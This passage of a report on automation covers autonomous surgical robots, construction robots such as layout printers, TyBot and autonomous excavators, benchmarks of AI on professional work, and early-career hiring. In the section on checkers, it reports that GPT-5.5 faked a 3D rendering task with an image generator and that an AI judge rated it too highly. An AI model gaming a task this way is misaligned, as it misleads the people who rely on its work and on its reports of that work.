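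SRT-H handled eight organs of different shapes, but a robot operating alone could also meet more unusual anatomy. A surgeon who finds a duct in a place she has never seen can stop and call a colleague. To do the same, a robot would need to detect that the case lies outside its training, and the software that judged the phases in the rabbits failed to detect such cases.

Bleeding may be the hardest thing to teach a robot to handle. SRT-H still worked when Kim's team dyed the tissue red, which shows that it tolerated a change of colour. But blood also wells up and hides the vessel, and bleeding gets worse with every second of delay. SRT-H learned to recover from failures that researchers created on purpose, but nobody can tear a patient's artery to record the repair, so the alternatives are live animals and simulation. Nelson's group has built a model that generates surgical video in response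 to a robot's movements, but Yee and colleagues caution that skills learned in simulation still transfer unreliably to real soft tissue.

### Responsibility, trials and consent

The law currently handles responsibility by keeping a surgeon in charge. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon controls the instruments and answers for safety. Lee and colleagues note that the more autonomous robots fit this arrangement only because a surgeon reviews their actions in advance. A Level 4 robot would make medical decisions, and this might count as practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. The agency might also put such robots in its highest risk class, which requires its strictest review.

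Before accepting liability for a robot's mistakes, a manufacturer or hospital would want trials to measure how often the robot fails. Showing with 95 percent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 operations takes about 3,000 operations without a serious error. The regulator has often required less evidence than that. Only 19 of the 49 robots in Lee's review had clinical data, and 44 reached the market by showing that they resembled an existing device. Robots could therefore become more autonomous through a series of small changes, none of which prompts a large trial.

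Patients need the same evidence to give consent. A patient can't weigh a robot against a surgeon if the robot has operated only on eight pig organs. If it had a good record with people, she could compare the two, and she might accept a slightly higher risk to have her operation next week rather than next year. She might also want a person to be answerable for the operation, which would be a reasonable preference however skilled the robot became.

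Supervision could keep surgeons employed even after robots become skilful. A surgeon who must be ready to take over within seconds can't leave the room, so the hospital would save little of her time until one surgeon could safely watch several operations at once.

### Forecasts for surgeons

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming human surgeons by 2053. They expected it to drive a truck by 2027 and write a bestselling book by 2049. The organisers repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

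In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the organisers asked when surgeons and three other occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself. The forecasts therefore cover skill and cost, but not whether patients or regulators would accept the machines.

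The researchers' forecasts are unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, their date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. In 2017 they expected AI to take 45 years to outperform people at all tasks but 120 years to automate all jobs, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. They were also too cautious about writing. They expected AI to produce high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so in 2022. Robots may also perform surgery before 2053, but AI could learn to write essays from billions of written examples, and its mistakes did not injure patients.

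Musk's dates are much earlier. In January 2026 he gave a three-year forecast for Optimus, which The Independent reported meant "three years at scale", making the deadline January 2029. According to Fortune (2026), he expected great Optimus surgeons to outnumber human surgeons by 2030. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, did not find the claim credible.

Musk is right that surgeons are scarce and take many years to train. Nelson and colleagues cite a projected US shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 by 2036. A humanoid could also use instruments and operating rooms designed for people, which is why Liang's team tested one, the G1. But a senior surgeon controlled the G1 for every cut, and Musk expects AI to take over that control.

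The move from animals to people has also been slow. STAR had done its suturing in four pigs by 2021, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients. To meet Musk's deadline, Optimus would have to learn to operate, succeed in animal and human trials, win regulatory approval and go into mass production in just over two years.

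## Can robots take over construction work?

Building sites vary widely and change every day as work proceeds, but robots on commercial sites print floor plans onto concrete, tie reinforcing steel, dig, and drive piles. Each machine does one repetitive task, while people set it up, keep it supplied and do the work around it. Construction is the job family most exposed to robots, but no robot yet does the whole job of a bricklayer, plumber or electrician.

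### Why building is less repetitive than it looks

Laying 5,000 bricks resembles factory work, except that a bricklayer has to move along the wall, over muddy ground and up scaffolding that rises with the building. A corridor that was empty on Monday may hold a stack of plasterboard on Tuesday. The electrician, the plumber and the duct installer may all need the same half-metre above the corridor ceiling, and if the plumber first runs a pipe in the wrong place, the duct won't fit. A robot that could work anywhere in the building would need to transfer its skills to new settings, which Rivière and Denain identified as the main bottleneck for robots in general.

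Some construction tasks repeat often enough for a specialised machine, including marking out floors, laying blocks, tying reinforcing steel, finishing drywall (plasterboard), digging and driving piles. Repair is less predictable, because the plumber often has to open a wall to find out what is wrong. Fitting new pipes in an old house means working around joists that aren't on any drawing, and coordinating the trades depends mostly on the foreman's judgement. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that for years the most successful machines on sites were small ones that did one repetitive task.

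Builders can also move work into factories, where conditions suit robots. Reframe Systems, a house-builder founded by former Amazon Robotics executives, has raised $40 million and will build a second automated factory for house components in Massachusetts (Quirke, 2026, *Former Amazon Robotics executives take on house-building*). Someone still has to prepare the ground and join the components on site.

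### Marking out floors

Before building interior walls, workers mark the walls' positions on the floor, traditionally with chalk lines. Layout robots print these lines from a digital drawing. In *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout*, Caputo, Ammar and Johnson (2024) compared an HP layout robot with the traditional method in a closed room of about nine square metres, running three trials of each.

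| Average time | By hand | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 8 min 8 s | 15 min 28 s |
| Marking out | 26 min 59 s | 23 min 29 s |
| Waiting | none | 19 s |
| Total | 35 min 7 s | 39 min 16 s |

The robot printed 13 percent faster than people could mark out the floor, but set-up took long enough to cancel this gain. At these speeds, the robot would be faster overall on any floor larger than about 20 square metres. It needed one operator, while the manual method traditionally takes two workers.

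At a labourer's wage, using the robot would have cost more than working by hand. HP charged 20 cents per square foot, or $19.74 for the room. At $22.29 an hour, the average wage of a construction labourer in Virginia, two people working by hand would have cost about $26, and one person with the robot about $34 including HP's fee. If the speeds stayed the same on a large floor, the robot would be cheaper only where each worker cost the firm more than about $39 an hour. Skilled workers could well cost more than that once benefits and insurance are included.

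Makers report much larger gains. One person can mark out 10,000 to 15,000 square feet a day, according to Dusty Robotics' *It's Not Layout, It's a Language*, which is five to seven times the HP robot's rate in the small room. The company's *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* reports more than 300 million square feet printed so far. In the case study *Alston Construction lays out a robotic distribution center 12x faster*, one operator finished in five days a job that had taken four people 15 days. A distribution centre is close to ideal for a layout robot because it has a huge open floor and few obstacles. A contractor dividing up a small office can expect results closer to those in the small room.

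### Laying blocks, tying steel and finishing walls

Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, is a long robotic arm on a truck that lays concrete blocks. It built a community centre in Western Australia in 2020 at an average of 174 blocks an hour and a peak of 228, according to The Market Online. By February 2024 a newer version had reached 330 an hour with three staff, in a test FBR ran at its own factory in front of a customer. The test wall had 751 blocks, which take a little over two hours to lay at that rate, so the test is weak evidence of a week's output on a windy site with late deliveries. Electronics360's *Bricklaying robot stacks 360 blocks an hour to speed up homebuilding* (2025) reports that the latest machine laid more than 285 an hour in trials, although the headline gives 360.

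The machine also needs a different kind of wall, which according to The Robot Report combines specially shaped blocks and adhesive with a cladding such as render. An architect has to choose this system before building starts, and someone has to apply the cladding afterwards.

Tying steel is even more repetitive. Before workers pour a concrete bridge deck, they lay a grid of steel bars and wire the bars together where they cross. TyBot, a robot from Advanced Construction Robotics, travels over the deck and ties the bars. The maker says it makes about 1,200 ties an hour, compared with 150 to 250 for a worker, and gives a starting price of $425,500 (Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0*). If labour costs $50 an hour, a contractor would have to save about 8,500 hours of it to recover that price. According to Global Construction Review, two workers and a crane operator can take up to four hours to assemble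 the machine, and then one supervisor watches it and reloads the wire.

TyBot, a robot that ties rebar, saves much less labour than its speed suggests. ForConstructionPros reported that a contractor used it on two of a Pennsylvania bridge's four spans and spent 34 percent fewer hours on most of the tying. If one supervisor and a robot replaced six workers, the saving would be about 83 percent. Set-up, waiting for other workers to place the steel, and ties the robot couldn't reach probably account for much of the difference. Even 34 percent may be too high, because the contractor, which the article calls BCC, was probably Brayman Construction Corporation, whose owner founded the robot's maker. The Texas transport department (TxDOT) has no such connection, and its construction director in Odessa says in TxDOT's *Next gen innovation* that one worker with a joystick is faster than a tying crew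 and avoids the damage that bending does to knees and backs.

The start-up Canvas makes a worker-controlled machine that sprays filler over the joints between drywall boards and then sands them smooth. Canvas says the machine cuts the time to finish a wall from five days to two, while an article by the software company Bluebeam compares it with a three-day manual process for a less demanding finish. These figures are calendar days, and part of the manual process is waiting for coats of filler to dry, so going from five days to two does not mean that workers' hours fall by 60 percent.

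Shorter training may matter more for jobs. Bluebeam reports that a crew can produce high-quality work after four months with the machine, whereas an apprentice takes about four years to learn consistent finishing. If that is right, contractors could recruit from a much larger pool, which would ease labor shortages but weaken the bargaining position of experienced finishers.

### Digging and driving piles

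Earthmoving suits robots better than work inside a building because few other trades are on site yet, a digital plan describes the shape to dig, and a machine can go back over spots where it has left too much soil. Bedrock Robotics, a company led by former Waymo engineers, fits excavators with sensors and a learned control model. It first tested them under supervision on a 130-acre site in Phoenix, where they loaded human-driven trucks. By the time Equipment World published *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*, they had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth.

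In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics began running excavators with no operator in the cab. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) names three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada and two earthmoving jobs, at least one of them in Texas. The excavators clear ground and make rough cuts ahead of finer work. A site manager sets the plan, and a machine that gets stuck alerts a person who can help remotely. Oitzman doesn't report how fast the machines work or how many each remote helper supports, so the saving in labour is unknown. Investors are still optimistic. In October, Bedrock raised another $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion (Thibault, *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding*).

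Robots already do some of the work of pile-driver operators, the occupation with the highest robot-exposure score. Solar farms stand on thousands of nearly identical steel piles, and Built Robotics converts excavators into robots that install them. When it launched the machine in 2023, the company estimated that a crew of two could install 300 piles a day with it, compared with about 100 for a conventional crew (pv magazine). In September 2025 the contractor Blattner agreed to use dozens of the machines across the United States and Canada. By then, the robots had worked on five Blattner projects, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025).

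The figures from real projects are lower than the launch estimate. In ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, Built's chief executive says that on some projects the robots did 2.5 times as much in a week as traditional methods when they ran 24 hours a day. If a conventional crew works 50 hours a week and the robots ran for all 168, the robots worked 3.4 times as long for 2.5 times the output, so they were slower per hour. Their advantage is that they can work at night, provided somebody brings piles and fuel. They can also lift piles heavier than the 500 pounds that people can handle, which may let engineers redesign the foundations.

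### Humanoids on a building site

A humanoid robot could in principle climb the same ladders as a worker, use the same tools and switch between tasks. No humanoid was operating in the field by August 2026, according to *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026). Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues have since put one on an active site, as described in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), but two operators steered the robot, a Unitree G1, with a headset and foot pedals. It made 20 attempts at each of two tasks.

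The robot picked up a stray tool, walked about four metres and put it in a bin every time, but it took 72 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for the operators by hand. It covered a sheet of paper with paint in 16 of 20 attempts and took 149 seconds, compared with 47 by hand. Most failures came from a poor grip on the roller, and the motors overheated in long sessions.

Remote control of this kind saves no labour, because the operator has to work for as long as the robot does. It could spare workers strain and danger. The system also records every session as training data for a robot that might later work alone.

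### If a machine does 30 percent of a bricklayer's hours

SAM, a bricklaying machine made by the American company Construction Robotics, applies mortar and places bricks. A mason works beside it, building the corners and window openings and inspecting the wall, according to Projul, a company that sells software to contractors. In a hypothetical crew of ten bricklayers who each work 40 hours a week, if long straight stretches of wall account for 30 percent of their hours, a machine that lays those stretches would take over 120 of the crew's 400 weekly hours.

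| Hours per week | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long straight stretches of wall | 120 | 0 |
| Corners, openings, wall ties, repairs and checking | 280 | 280 |
| Setting up, loading and moving the machine | 0 | 40 |
| Correcting bricks and tidying joints | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 340 |

The machine takes over 30 percent of the hours but saves only 15 percent, or one and a half of the ten jobs. Its operator lines it up with the digital plan, fills it with bricks and mortar, and moves it as the wall rises. A skilled mason has to correct its work, because a trainee might not see that a row is drifting out of level. The labourers who bring bricks to the wall also keep their work, since the wall needs as many bricks as before.

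The saving shrinks when the machine stands idle. If rain or late deliveries stop it for two days out of five, it does only 72 hours' worth of bricklaying. The mason's correcting time falls to 12 hours, but the firm still pays the operator for 40, so the net saving is 20 hours. At $50 an hour, the machine would be worth $3,000 a week in good conditions and $1,000 in bad ones, before the cost of renting it. The Dutch start-up Monumental, which is trying to make such machines profitable, raised $32 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, according to Scottish Construction Now's *And finally… brick by brick*.

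### Estimating, scheduling and drawings

Language models can do more in the contractor's office than on the site. An estimator measures quantities from drawings and prices them, and software that reads drawings can count doors or add up lengths of pipe in seconds. But the estimator also has to notice that a crane can't reach the back of the plot, and decide how much to add to the bid. The construction economist de Valence wrote in *Recent Research on AI Effects on Employment and Work* that automated plan reading had not replaced estimators by late 2025. Construction was then among the American industries that used AI least, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

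AI can also do part of the work of scheduling and checking drawings. A model can draft the order of work for a standard building, but the draft goes out of date as soon as the plasterers finish late, and someone has to report the delay. Checking drawings against the building code is closer to pattern-based work because many rules, such as the minimum width of a door, are explicit, but the authority that enforces the code still has to accept the result. Researchers are also trying language models as site planners. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) compares one with standard optimisation algorithms at allocating tasks to robots.

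Robots on site create some of this office work. HP's layout robot needs a drawing file with separate layers for the lines to print, the obstacles and the reference points. On the Pennsylvania bridge, the contractor planned the steel placement in more detail than usual so that TyBot wouldn't have to wait.

### Shortages, productivity and jobs

Contractors want to automate mainly because they can't find enough workers. In a 2026 industry survey, 42 percent of respondents reported delays because they or their subcontractors were short of staff, according to Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency*. Surveys like this show how employers see the problem, but not how many would have filled their vacancies by offering higher pay.

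Sellers of robots sometimes overstate the labor shortage in construction. Oitzman's article repeats an estimate that more than 40 percent of construction workers will retire within five years, but it also says that 20 percent are over 55. These figures are unlikely to both be right, since at least half of the people retiring would now be 55 or younger. There is better evidence that the work is dangerous. Construction employs 7.5 percent of American workers and accounts for 20 percent of deaths at work, so its death rate is about three times that of other work.

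Low productivity is another reason to automate construction. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in a 2023 working paper that value added per worker in American construction was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Research on construction robots, including *CORNAV* (2026), a paper on how robots can navigate active sites, cites their work. But a robot that speeds up one task may save little labour on the whole building. If drywall finishing takes 4 percent of a project's labour hours and a robot halves that time, the project needs 2 percent fewer hours.

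Small firms have the least to gain because they have few jobs over which to spread the cost of a machine. Projul puts the lease of a Dusty printer at $5,000 to $8,000 a month and says it pays for itself quickly on projects above 50,000 square feet, which is too large a scale for a firm that renovates kitchens. Building codes also slow adoption. When Hadrian X built its first full house, independent engineers checked that it met the relevant standards (The B1M's *This Robot Built a House in 3 Days*). A contractor who brings an unfamiliar wall system to a new town may also need to satisfy its inspectors. Safety rules are unfinished too. According to CDC's *Transforming Construction*, researchers are still using computer models to work out how hard a robot can safely bump into a worker, since they can't test it on people.

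The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects construction employment to grow by 4.4 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to de Valence. Because the bureau treats new technology cautiously, the projection doesn't test whether robots will speed up. If the projection holds and the fifth of workers who are over 55 leave within ten years, the industry will have to recruit about 24 workers for every 100 it has now. Robots would therefore probably reduce openings for young people in the trades well before they eliminated any existing jobs.

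## How well do AI systems do entry-level professional work?

In 2026 the best language models matched or beat experienced professionals on most office tasks when researchers gave them clear instructions and every document they needed. They did worse on freelance projects that had taken people days, though the best score on those projects rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026. No model met the standard of a research group that tested them on its own staff's work.

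### What juniors do

A new lawyer, accountant, consultant or programmer spends much of the week on work that somebody more senior has already defined.

| Profession | Tasks a junior often gets | What the junior works from |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Reviewing contracts, checking citations, summarising cases, drafting routine letters | The firm's earlier documents |
| Accounting | Matching invoices to the ledger, reconciling bank statements, testing samples for an audit | Last year's files and the accounting rules |
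| Consulting | Collecting market data, building spreadsheets, summarising interviews, making slides | The manager's outline and earlier reports |
| Software | Fixing bugs, writing tests, coding small features to a specification | The existing code |

These tasks look pattern-based because a junior employee can follow an earlier example and a senior colleague soon corrects the result. People already give some of them to AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common use of Claude in November 2025 was correcting errors in software, which made up 6 percent of conversations on Claude's website and about 10 percent of the requests that business customers' software sent to the model.

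Junior professionals also do work that nobody has defined for them, such as finding out which version of a contract is current, chasing a client for a missing invoice, and noticing that a manager's instructions contradict each other. Most tests of AI leave this work out because their designers need tasks that begin with complete instructions.

### Thousands of short written tasks

The test with the widest coverage comes from MIT. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,648 tasks from O*NET for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 turned each task into one or two realistic cases of about 150 words that contained all the information needed. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each case in at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from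 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them.

Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of AI answers scored 7 or higher, meaning a manager would accept them without edits. About 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. These averages include models from as early as June 2023. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best available models scored 7 or higher on 60 percent of answers in the spring of 2024 and on more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. They reached 80 percent only on tasks that take about five minutes or less.

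Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The results for all 41 models fit this equation:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The equation gives a success rate of 63 percent for a one-hour task and 57 percent for a ten-hour task. Earlier work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a slope of −1.08 on software and research tasks, which is four times as steep. With that slope, a model with a 60 percent success rate on one task would have a 34 percent success rate on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the kind of task, since METR's tasks usually had a definite right answer. If they are right, juniors in most professions can't expect longer assignments to protect them from automation.

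Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 49.8 percent. The rate was 55.6 percent for both computer work and business and financial work, and 63.9 percent for office support. The legal figure comes from 600 ratings, or about 120 cases, and includes answers from models that were more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do legal work.

Mertens and colleagues project that the best models will succeed on 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?* that an earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings, projected 80 to 95 percent by 2029. The newer projection assumes that the failure rate keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it halved every two and a half years, a failure rate of 30 percent in late 2025 would fall to 15 percent in early 2028 and 7.5 percent in the second half of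 2030. The researchers consider this pace the fast end of what is likely, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate.

The format suits lawyers, whose advice can fit into 700 words, better than accountants, who deliver spreadsheets, or programmers, whose code has to run. Raters also saw only the final text, so a rater who found a letter convincing might not have looked up the case it cited.

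### Expert work compared blind

OpenAI's test, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), requires AI systems to produce finished files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, including law, accounting and software development. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment prepares a price quotation in Excel that meets World Health Organization standards (summarised in Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

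For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's file with the professional's, without labels, and said which was better or called it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Removing the labels didn't completely hide which file came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*,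 an outside version of the test, covers newer models and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it compares models only with each other, not with people.

The reasons the models lost in 2025 help explain why they improved so quickly. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions fully, and GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt that told the model to look at its own pages removed the squares and, with other fixes, raised its win rate by five percentage points. A manager would notice a black square at once, but could much more easily miss the invented data and wrong calculations that all the models sometimes produced.

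GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues. Each task also comes with its full context, and the models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less of it. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of the tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can now look up what happened.

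### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test, using real projects that clients had already paid for on the freelance site Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost clients an average of $633. One project, which took 60 hours, required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features.

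Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. A project counts as a success only if most of them agree that the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it, so a nearly finished video gets no credit.

| Date | Best model | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
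| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose from roughly 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in about a year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the source of the November figure, gives 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The highest score is about twice what these other very capable models achieved, so an employer's results would depend heavily on which model it bought.

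Some of the earlier gains came from better working conditions. The first models had an hour per project and little useful software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July 2026 models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, about a quarter of the average freelancer's fee. An employer would also give a model time and software, so the better conditions make the test more realistic. They can't account for most of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first models and still scored under 4 percent.

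The index is a poor sample of junior office work because most of its projects involve design, video, architecture or sound, and it excludes anything that requires talking to the client. It is better evidence that AI can finish a whole paid project than that AI can do a trainee accountant's job.

### Why the same model scored 85 and 6 percent

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 6.3 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both results are for the same model, so the gap must come from differences between the tests. The table also includes APEX-Agents, in which the recruitment company Mercor tests AI systems on tasks for investment-banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham compared it with the other two tests.

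| | Mertens and colleagues | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Median 2.75 hours | Average 7 hours | Average 2 hours | Average 28.9 hours |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | Everything needed |
| Standard | A manager would accept it without edits | At least as good as an expert's version | Facts on a checklist | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
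| Who checks | Workers in the occupation | Experts in the occupation | An AI model | Three trained evaluators |
| Best score reported | Above 70% (late 2025) | 84.9% (2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

Task length explains little of the gap of nearly 80 points. By the Mertens equation, going from a 7-hour task to a 29-hour task lowers the success rate by only about four percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Appel and colleagues, however, found that Claude's success in real conversations fell as the time a person would need for a task rose.

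The kind of output matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which language models do well. Remote Labor Index projects involve 3D models, animations and drawings that have to stay consistent from one file to the next. In the index's first round of tests, 46 percent of the failed projects were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete. A junior lawyer's work is more like the GDPval tasks, while an architect's assistant does work more like the index's projects.

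The effect of supplied context is clearest when models have to find it themselves. APEX-Agents puts the documents a lawyer needs among files about other clients, and in February 2026 the best model passed only 30 percent of its tasks. Mercor had also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the irrelevant files don't fully explain the result. Epoch AI gave models work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and left them to find the background and use the tools themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65 percent of the marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee either. Epoch is one employer with specialised work, but its test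 comes closest to a manager giving a new recruit a task.

The same work can score differently depending on the quality required. The Mertens answers scored 60 percent when they had to be acceptable, 50 percent when they had to be average and 27 percent when they had to be better than average. An internal summary may only need to be acceptable, while a contract that a client will sign needs to be at least as good as one written by a competent lawyer.

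The choice of checker can matter just as much. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models until its scores matched human evaluators' scores. The judge then scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9 percent when people gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A checker would have had to open the 3D file to discover this.

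Human checking also has limits, since two experts grading the same GDPval comparison agreed 71 percent of the time. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4 percent agreement, but that was easy to reach because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

### What checking costs

GDPval's researchers estimated the savings when an expert tries the model first and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. With one try, her expected time is

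hours = c + (1 − p) × h

where c is the time to check the model's work, p is the chance that it is good enough, and h is the time to do the task by hand. Suppose a task takes seven hours and checking takes one. If p is 0.476, the 2025 score, she spends about 4.7 hours on average. If p is 0.849, she spends about 2.1 hours, a saving of 70 percent. In a firm where a senior colleague already checks the junior's work, part of c isn't even a new cost.

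The formula assumes that she recognises every bad result. If she misses one in five, and 15 percent of the model's results are bad, 3 percent of all the work she passes on is bad. A firm has to compare that rate with the current error rate of its juniors and their supervisors, which few firms measure.

### Reviewing a contract

Suppose a company asks its law firm to review a 40-page contract for payroll services, and the firm has a written list of the terms it normally accepts. A junior lawyer would take roughly these steps.

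| Step | What a model can do | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the documents and instructions | List the attachments that the contract mentions | Whether any are missing, and what the client cares about |
| Sort the clauses by subject | Nearly all of it, in minutes | Little, because mistakes are easy to see |
| Compare each clause with the firm's usual terms | Mark the differences and quote them | Clauses that the model didn't mark |
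| Rank the differences by risk | Suggest an order | Whether the order fits this client's business |
| Draft replacement wording | Write a full draft | Whether it fits the contract's definitions |
| Report to the partner | Write the summary | Whether the quotations and clause numbers are right |

Most of the junior's reading and writing falls in the middle rows, where current models are strongest. Tests that give complete instructions leave out the kind of work in the first row.

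Missed clauses are the main danger. Suppose clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to "the fees", which looks like the firm's usual limit of one year's fees. But a schedule on page 38 defines "the fees" as those paid in the previous month, which cuts the limit to a twelfth. A model that checks each clause against the list could pass clause 14 as normal, and a partner who reads only the marked clauses would miss the problem.

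Small error rates add up over the terms of a contract, as they do over a robot's steps. If a contract has eight unusual terms and the model finds each one 95 percent of the time, it finds all eight only 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). A human reviewer who catches 80 percent of what the model missed raises the chance of finding all eight to 92 percent. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which is doubtful if she has read the model's report first. A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer, and the critic agent in the Remote Labor Index improved the work, but two models may miss the same term for the same reason.

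Suppose the junior lawyer needs six hours by hand, three of them for reading and comparing. With a model, she might spend an hour collecting documents, an hour and a half reading the contract for anything the model missed, and 45 minutes correcting the draft and checking the quotations. That would take three and a quarter hours in total, saving a little under half her time. The firm could save more by skipping her reading on low-value contracts, where a missed clause would cost less than her time.

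Law firms face the same training problem as radiology departments, because lawyers usually learn to spot a bad clause by reviewing contracts themselves. First-year lawyers are the cheapest people to assign to check an AI system's work, but they are also the most likely to miss a definition deep in a long contract.

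## Has AI reduced the hiring of young workers?

A law firm that gives a first-year lawyer's reading to a model can save money by recruiting fewer first-years, without dismissing anyone. Employers seem to be doing this. Since late 2022, firms in the United States and France have cut their hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to language models than in others. AI probably caused part of the difference, but researchers haven't settled how much, because the best-known estimate falls by about half once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

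### What the payroll records show

That estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They kept only the firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The sample is large enough to follow groups too small for most surveys to track, such as bookkeepers in their early twenties.

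They matched each worker's job title to an occupation and gave the occupation its beta score from the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Then they sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and compared workers of different ages within each group. Job titles were missing for about 30 percent of the sample, so they filled the gaps with the same worker's titles from other months where they could.

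Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The August 2026 version summarizes this as a 19 percent relative decline. Made-up headcounts with the same percentages illustrate what "relative" means here.

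| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 1,000 | 890 |
| Young workers in other jobs | 1,000 | 1,100 |

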